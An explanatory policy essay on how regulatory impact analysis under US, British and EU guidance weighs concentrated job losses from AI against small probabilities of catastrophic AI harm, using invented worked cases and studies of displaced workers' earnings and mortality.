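# How regulatory impact analysis should weigh concentrated economic harms against catastrophic AI risks

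## What a regulatory impact analysis counts, and which rules govern it now

A regulatory impact analysis is a government's estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. American federal agencies have written these analyses for most large rules since the early 1980s, and the British government and the European Commission have their own versions. The underlying method, cost-benefit analysis, expresses as many effects as possible in money and compares the total costs with the total benefits. It works best on subjects like air pollution, where the harms are familiar and have been measured for decades.

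Governments considering rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face two very different harms. One is job loss, which falls heavily on some workers while other people gain from the same change. The other is a small chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity. The dollar estimate for job loss depends considerably on whether the analysis takes into account who bears the losses. Analysts estimate the harm from a catastrophe by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, so the result is no more reliable than the probability they use.

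Two invented cases, which are not forecasts, illustrate this with numbers. In the displacement case, one million workers each lose $100,000, for a total of $100 billion, and $70 billion of that reappears as gains to households with incomes of $200,000. In the catastrophe case, a 1-in-20,000 chance of an event that kills five-ninths of the US population of 330 million has an expected cost of about $110 billion. The two totals are set close together so that a change of method can reverse their order.

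### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

In the United States, the duty to prepare a regulatory impact analysis comes from presidential orders, not a general statute. Ronald Reagan first tied cost-benefit analysis to White House review in Executive Order 12291. Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in effect. Under it, agencies send their significant rules, with the analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

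The full analysis is for "economically significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harm jobs, competition or public health, among other things. The effect can be a benefit or a cost. A rule that cut the probability in the catastrophe case by one percent of its value would avert $1.1 billion of expected harm. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $110 million a year, which is still above the threshold.

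This system used to exclude agencies that Congress made partly independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Donald Trump brought them in with Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, and two months later OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explained what they must do. This matters for AI because some of the likelier regulators of AI products are such agencies.

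### From baseline to net benefits

The analyst first describes the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. This is difficult for AI because the baseline has to include how fast the technology would spread anyway. The analyst then sets out the alternatives, usually the agency's preferred rule, a stricter version and a looser one. For each alternative, the analyst estimates how the world would differ from the baseline, puts money values on the differences where possible, and converts future amounts to present value. Net benefits are benefits minus costs, and the alternative with the highest net benefits has the strongest economic case.

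The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) is a current example. It supports a proposal to loosen emission requirements for some oil and gas wells. Agency staff set out the baseline, profiled the owners of low-output wells, modelled supply and demand with and without the compliance costs, and projected the results from 2027 to 2050. The analysis also covers emissions, health, and market and employment effects, and it ends by comparing costs and benefits and discussing what the staff could not quantify.

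The summary of that analysis has one table for the gain in economic surplus, in dollars, and another for the increase in emissions. The dollar total excludes any effect reported only in tons or in words, and a hurried reader will look no further than the total. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, complains that agencies under Trump have been overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. Whether or not he is right about a particular rule, any effect without a dollar value can be left out of the total this way, including a catastrophe whose probability nobody will quantify.

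Discounting can change the result nearly as much. An amount B that arrives in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 7 percent, 100 dollars due in 30 years is worth 13 dollars today. At 3 percent it is worth 41 dollars, and at 2 percent, 55 dollars. The 100,000 dollars that each worker loses in the displacement case is already a present value, the discounted sum of the pay lost over a career.

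### Money values, transfers and the compensation test

The standard measure of value is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to gain a benefit or avoid a harm. Analysts can often infer it from prices when a good is sold in a market. For the risk of death, the evidence comes largely from wages.

Suppose 10,000 workers each receive an extra 1,200 dollars for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they receive 12 million dollars, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. That 12 million dollars is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death. The VSL is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, or a judgement of what a named person is worth. American agencies apply an average VSL to everybody, rich or poor.

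The cost in the catastrophe case is based on the VSL. A 1-in-20,000 chance of an event that kills five-ninths of the population gives each person a 1-in-36,000 risk of dying in it. At a VSL of $12 million, avoiding that risk is worth about $333 per person, or $110 billion across 330 million people. This arithmetic does not settle whether an analyst can learn anything about everyone dying at once from people's trade-offs over small, separate job risks.

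A payment that only moves money from one party to another, such as a tax, is classed as a transfer. The payer loses what the recipient gains, so the two cancel in an unweighted total. Leiserson's October 2026 proposal, *Reforming regulation*, shows how much this can leave out. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, which it expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one of these measures, its cost-benefit analysis identified only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs, and left out tax revenue because it was a transfer.

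Leiserson concludes that tax and benefit rules, roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023, should be exempt from the requirement. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the requirement poses a difficulty for AI policy, because a conventional analysis of a rule that paid an income to displaced workers would show an administrative cost and few benefits.

In the displacement case, the same convention removes $70 billion of the workers' $100 billion loss, because the wages employers no longer pay become profits or lower prices for better-off households. Only the remaining $30 billion is a net loss. This reduces the counted loss from about the size of the catastrophe's to little more than a quarter of it.

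The usual justification for letting gains offset losses is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The displacement case fails because the winners' gain of $70 billion cannot cover the $100 billion loss. If the same households had gained $101 billion, the change would have passed, even though the million workers would be just as badly off.

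As Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, points out, this way of adding up implicitly gives a dollar the same weight whoever gains or loses it. Economists have three ways of bringing the "who" back in:

- Income weights multiply each dollar by a number that is larger for poorer people, so the total itself changes. If the displaced workers earn less than the households that gain, the 100 billion grows relative to the 70 billion.
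- A social welfare function starts further back. The analyst estimates how well off each person is in each outcome, deaths included, and a formula turns all of those levels into one score for ranking the outcomes. This can move both harms.
- An equity analysis leaves the totals alone and reports beside them which groups gain and lose. The figures of 30 billion and 110 billion stand, and the decision-maker judges what the pattern of losses is worth.

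Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft of the American guidance for OMB, prefers the last of these. In this view, a weighted total mixes a rule's efficiency and fairness in one figure, when decision-makers and the political process should weigh the two.

### The American guidance: back to 2003

OMB explains how an agency should do all this in a document called Circular A-4. It issued the circular on 17 September 2003, replaced it on 9 November 2023, and has since gone back to the 2003 text.

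American practice went furthest toward income weighting in the 2023 version of Circular A-4. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) sets out the main terms. The circular allowed but did not require agencies to apply income weights. OMB recommended a value of 1.4 for the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Agencies could make the weighted estimate their primary one unless it was less informative about the rule's effects on welfare, but they always had to publish the unweighted estimate.

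Two other changes affected how agencies could weigh catastrophes. OMB dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, the assumption that a gamble is worth exactly its average outcome. Under that assumption, a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing 2,200 trillion dollars, the total value of the deaths in the catastrophe case, counts the same as a certain loss of 110 billion. Without it, an agency had more room to argue that the gamble is worse. OMB also let agencies count effects on people abroad in some cases. An AI disaster would be unlikely to affect only the United States, and one that killed the same share of the world's population would kill about 25 times as many people as the catastrophe case assumes.

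The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, but to most other final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the old one. Some accounts therefore date the rescission to January, but OMB's memorandum, M-25-15, is dated 12 February, so the 2023 text governed those final rules for about six weeks. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions an objection to the switch under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which bears on how OMB makes such guidance, but the reinstatement remains in effect.

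Under the 2003 circular, an agency adds up dollars without weighting them by income and separately describes how benefits and costs fall on different groups. It could at most include a weighted total as a supplement. The discount rates are again 3 and 7 percent, instead of the 2 percent in the 2023 text. The analysis focuses on citizens and residents of the United States and reports effects abroad separately.

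The 2003 text gives rare disasters no special treatment. The agency should generally assume risk neutrality and explain any departure from it. For rules with effects above a billion dollars a year, it must provide a formal analysis of the probabilities. Where it cannot quantify a benefit, it can ask how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. An analysis can include a catastrophic AI risk under these rules, but the risk enters at its expected value, which is 110 billion dollars in the invented case, and an analyst who wants to use a higher figure has to justify it.

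### Cost caps and the October 2025 memo

An agency whose rule does well in a cost-benefit analysis under Circular A-4 must now also comply with Executive Order 14192, which requires it to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one. The order also required the total cost of all new rules finalised in fiscal year 2025, net of repeals, to be "significantly less than zero", and it directs OMB's director to set each agency a cost allowance for every later year. These cost limits do not take benefits into account. A rule that cost $2 billion and prevented expected deaths valued at $10 billion would easily pass the cost-benefit test but still use up $2 billion of the agency's allowance.

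Regulations issued with respect to a national security function are among those exempt from the cap. An agency could plausibly claim this exemption for some rules against catastrophic misuse of AI, but it would be much harder to claim for a rule about layoffs. The cap may therefore restrict rules on the two harms unequally, for reasons unrelated to the size of the harms.

Repealing rules has become easier. On 21 October 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-36 on the review of deregulatory actions, signed by OIRA's acting administrator, Jeffrey Bossert Clark. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes Clark blaming the "ossification of the regulatory process" for slowing the administration's agenda. The memorandum cuts OIRA's time for reviewing a deregulatory action from 90 days to 28, or to 14 where the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face. According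 to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, OMB also wants agencies to skip public comment where the case for repeal is purely legal, and presumes that deregulatory actions are exempt from certain analyses that other executive orders call for.

The part most relevant to cost-benefit analysis lists benefits that an agency need not quantify when it deregulates. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, gives the example of "increases in the scope of private freedom". An agency that wanted to repeal a safety rule for AI developers could weigh an unquantified gain in freedom against the deaths the rule was expected to prevent, and the analysis would not show which was larger.

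Shapiro thinks the memo may end an era in which presidents of both parties at least behaved as if analysis ought to guide regulation, and sees little reason now for a president who favours regulation to demand detailed analysis of strict rules. To the objection that Joe Biden's rewriting of Circular A-4 had already biased analysis in favour of regulation, Shapiro replies that earlier presidents, Biden included, tried to respect the norm even while bending it. That seems right, but the memo is narrower than the essay's tone suggests. It covers deregulatory actions and did not replace Circular A-4, so an agency proposing a new AI rule still works from the 2003 text.

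### Circular A-94, and whether anything newer exists

A second OMB document, Circular A-94, covers cost-benefit analysis of federal programmes rather than rules. OMB revised it on the same day in November 2023. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked that revision too, on 8 April 2025, and restored the 1992 version.

OMB's director updates an appendix of A-94 discount rates every year. The 2026 edition has a real rate of 2.0 percent for 20 and 30 years, the same as the rate in the defunct 2023 version of A-4. But *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) states that these rates do not apply to regulatory analysis, so an analysis of an AI rule would be wrong to cite the appendix for a 2 percent rate.

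On the public record, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force in December 2026. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no successor. In November 2026, Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, excerpted an article that was still arguing for tax and transfer rules to be exempt from OIRA's cost-benefit requirement, which suggests that the requirement had not lapsed. An unannounced or very recent change is possible.

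### Britain and the European Union

British departments use HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), a much shortened edition published in February. It defines appraisal as estimating the social value of the options and choosing the one that is best value for money. Social value covers all the benefits, costs and risks that affect the wellbeing of people living in the United Kingdom, including distributional effects. The American text, by contrast, treats distribution separately from its measure of value.

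Britain's Treasury allows income weights and encourages them in suitable cases, but does not require them. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new Green Book's stronger encouragement to use weights where they are relevant. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds that the new edition restates the importance of distributional and spatial analysis without adding major new guidance. The two accounts are compatible, since a department has more encouragement than it had in 2025 to weight the losses of displaced workers, but little more instruction in how to do it.

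A British appraisal should include the expected cost of a rare disaster, because social value is defined to include risks to wellbeing. The Treasury has also traditionally built an allowance for catastrophe into its discount rate. That allowance reduces the weight given to future benefits because a disaster might prevent anyone from enjoying them, but it does not include the benefit of preventing the disaster.

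The European Commission follows its Better Regulation guidelines of November 2021 and a longer accompanying toolbox of methods. Commission staff write an impact assessment for initiatives with significant economic, social or environmental effects, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft. Staff may compare options by cost-benefit analysis, by cost-effectiveness or by scoring them on several criteria. They must identify the groups that a measure would affect, but they do not have to apply income weights. For rare disasters, the Commission relies on risk assessment and the precautionary principle, which allows it to act against a serious danger before the science is settled, and so possibly before anyone can estimate the probability needed to calculate expected harm.

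## Defining the two harms and what a rule would change

A government decides whether to adopt a particular rule, so the analyst should count as a benefit only the part of a harm that the rule would remove. The most common mistake in this comparison is to rank the harms themselves, as if the government were choosing between a catastrophe and a wave of layoffs, though the catastrophe may be far worse.

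If the event in the catastrophe case had a 1 percent chance of happening, its expected cost would be $22 trillion, or 220 times what the displaced workers lose. A rule that cut that risk by one part in 200 would lower the chance by 1 in 20,000 and be worth $110 billion. A weaker rule that cut the risk by one part in 200,000 would be worth $110 million. A labour rule that prevented a tenth of the $30 billion net loss in the displacement case would be worth $3 billion, about 27 times as much as the weaker safety rule, although it addresses a far smaller harm.

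The harm a rule avoids counts as a benefit, and any good it prevents AI from doing counts as a cost. The analyst compares benefits and costs separately for each rule. If a labour rule and a safety rule both have benefits above their costs, the government can adopt both without determining which harm is worse.

### The baseline when AI changes every month

AI models improve from month to month, while a large rule usually takes a year or more to write. A baseline that was sensible in the proposal can be out of date by the time the rule is final.

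The baseline also has to include what AI developers already do. If every large developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, a rule requiring such tests adds benefits only through tests that would not otherwise have happened, including those developers would later have dropped. Analysts have to subtract voluntary testing from the rule's costs as well, because subtracting it only from the benefits biases the result against the rule.

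In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, an analysis of California's rules on automated decisions, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) counted only the "regulatory delta", meaning requirements that go beyond current law. They assumed that businesses fully comply with current law and left out future legislation. But if many businesses are breaking the existing law, a rule that restates it clearly could change their behaviour, and this method would record no effect.

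The 2003 Circular A-4 advises agencies to try more than one baseline when the choice matters, and it will nearly always matter for AI. At a minimum, an analyst could use a slow-adoption baseline and a fast-adoption one, record the date of each, and redo both before the final rule.

### Time horizon, and whose losses count

A probability is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. The 1-in-20,000 chance in the catastrophe case applies once, not every year. If it recurred every year for ten years, the total chance would be about 1 in 2,000 and the expected cost about $1.1 trillion before discounting. A longer horizon also includes more of the workers' lost pay, so an analyst who uses ten years for one harm and one year for the other partly determines which harm ranks higher.

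Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that discounting can make even an extreme harm look trivial over a long enough horizon. Livermore adds that extinction would prevent all future lives, a loss that the value of living people's lives does not include.

The national focus of the American guidance lowers the estimated cost of the catastrophe and raises that of displacement. Counting deaths worldwide would increase the expected cost of the catastrophe from $110 billion to about $2.7 trillion, if the event killed the same share of people everywhere and the analyst valued every death at $12 million. In the displacement case, suppose that $20 billion of the $70 billion in gains went to shareholders abroad. A national analysis would exclude those gains, and the net loss would grow from $30 billion to $50 billion. The analyst should use the same scope, national or global,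 for both harms.

### Rules that affect both harms at once

Some rules affect both harms. A rule that slows AI deployment, for example, delays job losses and the risk of catastrophe, along with the technology's benefits.

At a 3 percent discount rate, a rule that delayed both cases by one year would reduce the workers' loss from $100 billion to $97.1 billion, leaving them $2.9 billion better off. The households that would have gained would be $2 billion worse off. The expected cost of the catastrophe would fall by $3.2 billion, but only because of discounting, since people would face the same chance a year later. If researchers used the extra year to cut that chance by a tenth, the expected cost would instead fall by $13.9 billion. The delay would then have a net benefit of about $14.8 billion, and the rule would fail a cost-benefit test if losing a year of AI's other benefits, such as new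 medicines, cost more than that.

Levine (2025) discusses those other benefits in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a policy analysis for the Cato Institute, and argues that the cost of an AI rule includes the output it prevents and, in the long run, the products that never appear. An analyst should count these losses, but they are about as hard to observe as a catastrophe that never happens. To be consistent, an analyst who accepts a rough guess for the lost products should also accept one for the avoided deaths.

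A safety rule can also speed up the adoption of AI. When the European Commission assessed its proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, it expected all of its options to increase trust and therefore the use of AI. It concluded that the options that increased use more would also affect jobs more. On that view, a rule that lowers the risk of an accident may add to displacement, and the analyst should count the additional job losses among the rule's harms.

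### The European Commission's assessment of the AI Act

The Commission published its impact assessment in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. It preferred binding requirements for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for other systems. The alternatives it considered were a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk AI alone, and binding requirements for all AI.

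The cost estimate starts with a single AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission estimated that a supplier following normal business practice would spend at most around €10,000 on compliance. It cut this to €6,000 to €7,000 because it assumed companies would do about a third of the work anyway. It treated that as 4 to 5 percent of development costs and applied the percentage to its highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, which gave about €3 billion. Since it expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk, the final figure was €100 million to €500 million. Outside checks would add around €100 million. The totals exclude human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost the user of a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year where it was needed.

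The choice of baseline greatly affected estimates of the Act's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that worked on the cost study, replied that the 17 percent was CEPS's own upper bound, which covered every AI system and made no deduction for what companies already did. The €30 billion figure also seems to add up five years of investment. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from which systems they cover, what companies would have done anyway, and how many years they include.

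The Commission calculated the Act's costs as if no member state would pass its own AI law, even though it predicted that several would, at similar or even higher cost to businesses. This baseline made the Act look worse than it would have against the more likely future, in which it might have cost businesses little extra or saved them money.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the AI Act's costs in euros but describes nearly all its benefits in words. For citizens, the listed benefit is that the Act will reduce risks to their safety and fundamental rights. The Commission expected fewer deaths and injuries but did not estimate how many the Act would prevent. It expected AI to destroy some jobs, create some and transform many more, with an uncertain net effect. It compared the options by giving each one plus signs for how well it met the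 objectives. A footnote cites a European Parliament estimate that a common framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, but the Commission did not compare this estimate with the costs.

Even the cost side is incomplete. The UK government noted, in evidence for its own AI policy, that the study behind the EU figures calculated only compliance costs. The study left out costs passed on to consumers, the effect of banning some systems, and changes in trust. The Commission's totals therefore omit both of the harms in the worked cases.

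### California's assessment of its automated-decision rules

California's privacy agency expressed more of its analysis in dollars, but this did not help much with the automated-decision rules. The 2024 proposal required businesses that use automated technology for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to tell people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The same package required cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

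Behnke and colleagues estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $835 million for the automated-decision rules. They had no data to quantify the benefits of those rules. All the benefits they valued came from the audits and risk assessments reducing losses from cybercrime.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final 2025 version of its regulations estimates costs of $4.8 billion and benefits of $282 billion over ten years. The benefit total counts only reduced cybercrime, so it is not evidence for or against the rules on automated decisions.

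The total also depends heavily on the baseline and the time horizon. The agency expected benefits of $1 billion in 2028 and $111 billion in 2037, so the last year accounts for almost two-fifths of the ten-year total. Victims in California reported nearly $2.2 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2023. The rule could save fifty times that amount in 2037 only if cybercrime would grow enormously without it, or if reported losses are a small fraction of the real ones.

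The comparison with alternatives also looks unreliable. The agency's form lists the final rule as costing less and providing more benefits than both a looser version and a stricter one. The listed costs are $7.8 billion for the looser version and $19.6 billion for the stricter one, roughly what the percentages in the 2024 assessment would imply. The agency probably updated the estimate for its own rule but not for the alternatives.

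Behnke and colleagues initially projected 98,000 fewer jobs, and the agency's final figures are 92,000 jobs lost in 2028 and 358,000 created in 2037. These figures cover jobs that businesses cut because compliance is expensive or add later as cybercrime falls, not jobs lost to AI. The California Department of Finance (2024) asked for a breakdown by industry because it expected the rules to affect higher earners in information and professional services most. It also asked for an explanation of a projected 36 percent rise in statewide investment.

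CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, criticized the estimate from the other side, saying it seriously understated the costs, partly because it left out how companies and consumers would respond to the rules. That is a fair criticism of the costs, but it would apply equally to the unmeasured benefits. Businesses must comply with the automated-decision rules from 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

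### American pre-release access to frontier models

As far as the record shows, the US arrangement closest to the catastrophe case has no public analysis. It was set out in Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed in June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register. The order directs security agencies to secretly measure the cyber abilities of AI models, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and design a voluntary framework for developers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

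The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October, with no public account of which models it covers. The government may have an unpublished cost-benefit analysis, but the duty to write one applies to rules that agencies issue, not to presidential orders or voluntary agreements.

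The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, the arrangement imposes the burdens of a rule, including any delay to new models, without the analysis a rule would need. The administration considered such burdens informally. The Next Web reported that in May Trump rejected an earlier draft, which had a mandatory 90-day review, over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". No published estimate compared that potential loss with the risk a longer review might have removed.

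### Whether cost-benefit review could block frontier AI rules

Some people who favour rules on frontier AI (the most capable models) worry that cost-benefit review would block those rules. The cost of delaying a valuable product is fairly easy to put in dollars, while the benefit is a small change in the uncertain probability of a catastrophe. OIRA could press an agency to weaken the rule, or a court could strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for a decision without adequate reasons. The cost caps in Executive Order 14192 add to this worry.

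The record is less alarming. Agencies have withdrawn only around 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, for all reasons combined, and an administration that wants a strict rule can usually get it through. Courts have mostly asked agencies to explain their choices, not to quantify everything. One court upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises even though the agency had described its benefits only in words. However, judges have recently become less deferential to agencies, so these rulings are less reassuring than they were a few years ago.

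Livermore instead argues that the review process neglects inaction. OIRA reviews the rules that agencies propose but has little say over what they propose. A decision to do nothing about a catastrophic risk therefore gets no cost-benefit analysis, although a government is more likely to worsen such a risk by failing to act than by acting. Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including research subsidies and new laws. This would build on the "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under George W. Bush to urge agencies to act.

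The arithmetic of the catastrophe case supports Livermore's point that the cost-benefit method is not biased against such a rule once somebody supplies a probability. If the catastrophe would cost $2,200 trillion, a $1 billion rule passes if it lowers the probability by 1 in 2.2 million. But an opponent can reject the probability. Events in 2026 also suggest that cost-benefit review is not the main obstacle, since the mandatory 90-day review was abandoned before any agency had a rule to analyse.

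### The assumptions of the two worked cases

The table gives the two invented cases in full. Their headline totals are deliberately close so that the effect of each method is easy to see.

| Assumption | Displacement case | Catastrophe case |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI displaces one million US workers | An event kills five-ninths of the US population of 330 million, about 183 million people |
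| Probability | Certain | A single 1-in-20,000 chance |
| Loss per person | $100,000 for each worker | $12 million for each death, or about $333 for each person at risk |
| Headline total | $100 billion | $110 billion in expected cost |
| Gains to others | $70 billion to households with incomes of $200,000 | None |
| Unweighted net loss | $30 billion | $110 billion |
| Discounting | None beyond the workers' loss, which is already a present value | None |
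| Whose losses count | US residents | US residents |
| What the imagined rule does | Prevents the workers' losses and the matching gains | Removes the whole 1-in-20,000 chance |

The expected cost of the 1-in-20,000 chance is the same whether a rule eliminates a risk of that size or cuts a 1 percent risk by one two-hundredth. The cases leave out injuries, property damage, deaths abroad, people not yet born and the other benefits of AI. They also leave out the cost of carrying out each rule, so a larger figure in the table is not by itself a reason to adopt that rule first.

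## Measuring what workers lose when AI replaces their jobs

The $100,000 loss per worker in the displacement case is invented, but an analyst can build a real figure from decades of economic research on layoffs. The analyst estimates how many more people lose work than in the baseline, multiplies that number by the earnings each of them loses over the following years, adds the harm to health and families, and subtracts the gains to other people.

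### Counting the displaced workers

Most layoffs are ordinary turnover. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates that American layoffs averaged 7 percent of jobs per quarter between 1990 and 2011, or about 9 million a quarter at 2011 employment levels. Many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little financial loss. The million workers in the displacement case equal about a ninth of one quarter's layoffs, so counting every layoff at companies that had bought AI software would include many people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

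Layoff figures also miss the people whom employers never hire because of AI. These people probably lose less than a worker laid off after ten years at one firm, so the analyst should estimate their losses separately.

### Earnings lost over a career

Economists usually compare workers who lost their jobs with similar workers who kept theirs, and follow both groups for years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings in the long term. In the 1992 working paper behind that article, they tracked the quarterly pay of a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986, and compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the study had been with their employer for at least six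 years.

Some people leave a firm by choice or because they did the job badly. To limit the effect of these departures on their estimates, the economists looked separately at firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent from their late-1970s peak. Workers who left these firms began to earn less than expected about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, with little recovery after the third year. Workers who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years, so the 25 percent figure is too high for a typical departure.

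Laid-off manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who found new jobs in manufacturing lost 18 to 20 percent of their expected earnings, while those who left the sector lost 38 percent. If AI takes over a task at every employer in an industry, more workers will have to move to another kind of work and may face the larger loss. Workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms also fell behind. Using them as the comparison group lowered the estimated loss from displacement by about 20 percent, so an analyst who counts only the people laid off will miss some of the harm.

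The sample left out anyone who had no wages in Pennsylvania for a full calendar year. Some of those people had retired or moved to another state, but others had not found work, and their losses were probably the largest.

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate earnings losses nationwide. They studied men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when the firm cut at least 30 percent of its workforce. The men's losses over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent, averaged $77,557 in 2000 dollars (roughly $150,000 at 2026 prices), or 1.71 years of previous earnings. The comparable loss for women with similar job histories was 1.5 years of earnings.

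The loss depended greatly on the state of the economy. The last column of this table applies the results to a worker who earned $50,000.

| National unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of previous earnings | Loss for a worker who earned $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5.0 to 5.9 percent | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6.0 to 6.9 percent | 1.58 | $79,000 |
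| 7.0 to 7.9 percent | 2.07 | about $104,000 |
| 8 percent or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

For this worker, the $100,000 in the displacement case is two years' pay, which is more than the average loss but less than the loss in a deep recession. A million such workers would lose between $53 billion and $141 billion. The loss per worker may rise with the number of workers displaced, because a large enough wave of layoffs would push up unemployment. If so, multiplying a per-worker figure from good years by a very large number of workers would underestimate the total.

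The discount rate also affects the estimated loss, though less. Suppose a worker on $50,000 loses 30 percent of that pay in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four years and 10 percent in each of the following fifteen. The losses add up to $130,000. Their present value is about $105,000 at 3 percent and $84,000 at 7 percent, the two rates in the 2003 Circular A-4.

These estimates already include time out of work, since a worker with no job has no earnings that year. Adding a separate cost for lost pay during unemployment would count that loss twice. Workers can be unemployed for a long time. Davis and von Wachter cite a government survey in which only 49 percent of people who lost long-held jobs between 2007 and 2009 had work in January 2010.

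### How well the earnings estimates hold up

The main objection to these estimates is that employers choose whom to lay off. If they choose less productive workers, those workers might have fallen behind even if they had kept their jobs. Davis and von Wachter report a check that avoids this problem. It compares everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms, and the results were very similar. But the estimated losses fell by about a quarter when the comparison group also included people who had left their firms outside mass layoffs.

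Not all economists accept the large estimates. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists three studies from 2012 and 2013 in which economists question whether job loss itself causes large, lasting drops in earnings. But in more recent work on the Great Recession, *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) found substantial losses, as older studies had. The main reason was that hourly wages fell when people lost their jobs and then recovered slowly, if at all.

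A reasonable low estimate would cut the standard figure by a quarter, so $100,000 would become $75,000. A much lower estimate is harder to justify for workers with long service, though it may be right for people who had only just started a job.

### Deaths, health and families

Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s with death records from 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. The difference shrank quickly, but after twenty years the men's annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

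Sullivan and von Wachter checked whether employers had laid off less healthy men, or whether unstable firms had been less healthy places to work, and concluded that neither explained the rise in mortality among laid-off men. Mortality tended to rise more among men who lost more earnings.

These deaths can matter more to the comparison than the lost pay. One extra death per 1,000 displaced workers would mean 1,000 deaths among the million workers in the displacement case, adding $12 billion at a VSL of $12 million. Nobody gains from a death as an employer gains from a wage it no longer pays, so the whole $12 billion stays in the net total. Before counting these deaths, the net loss in the displacement case is $30 billion, compared with an expected cost of $110 billion for the catastrophe. About seven extra deaths per 1,000 workers would make the two equal.

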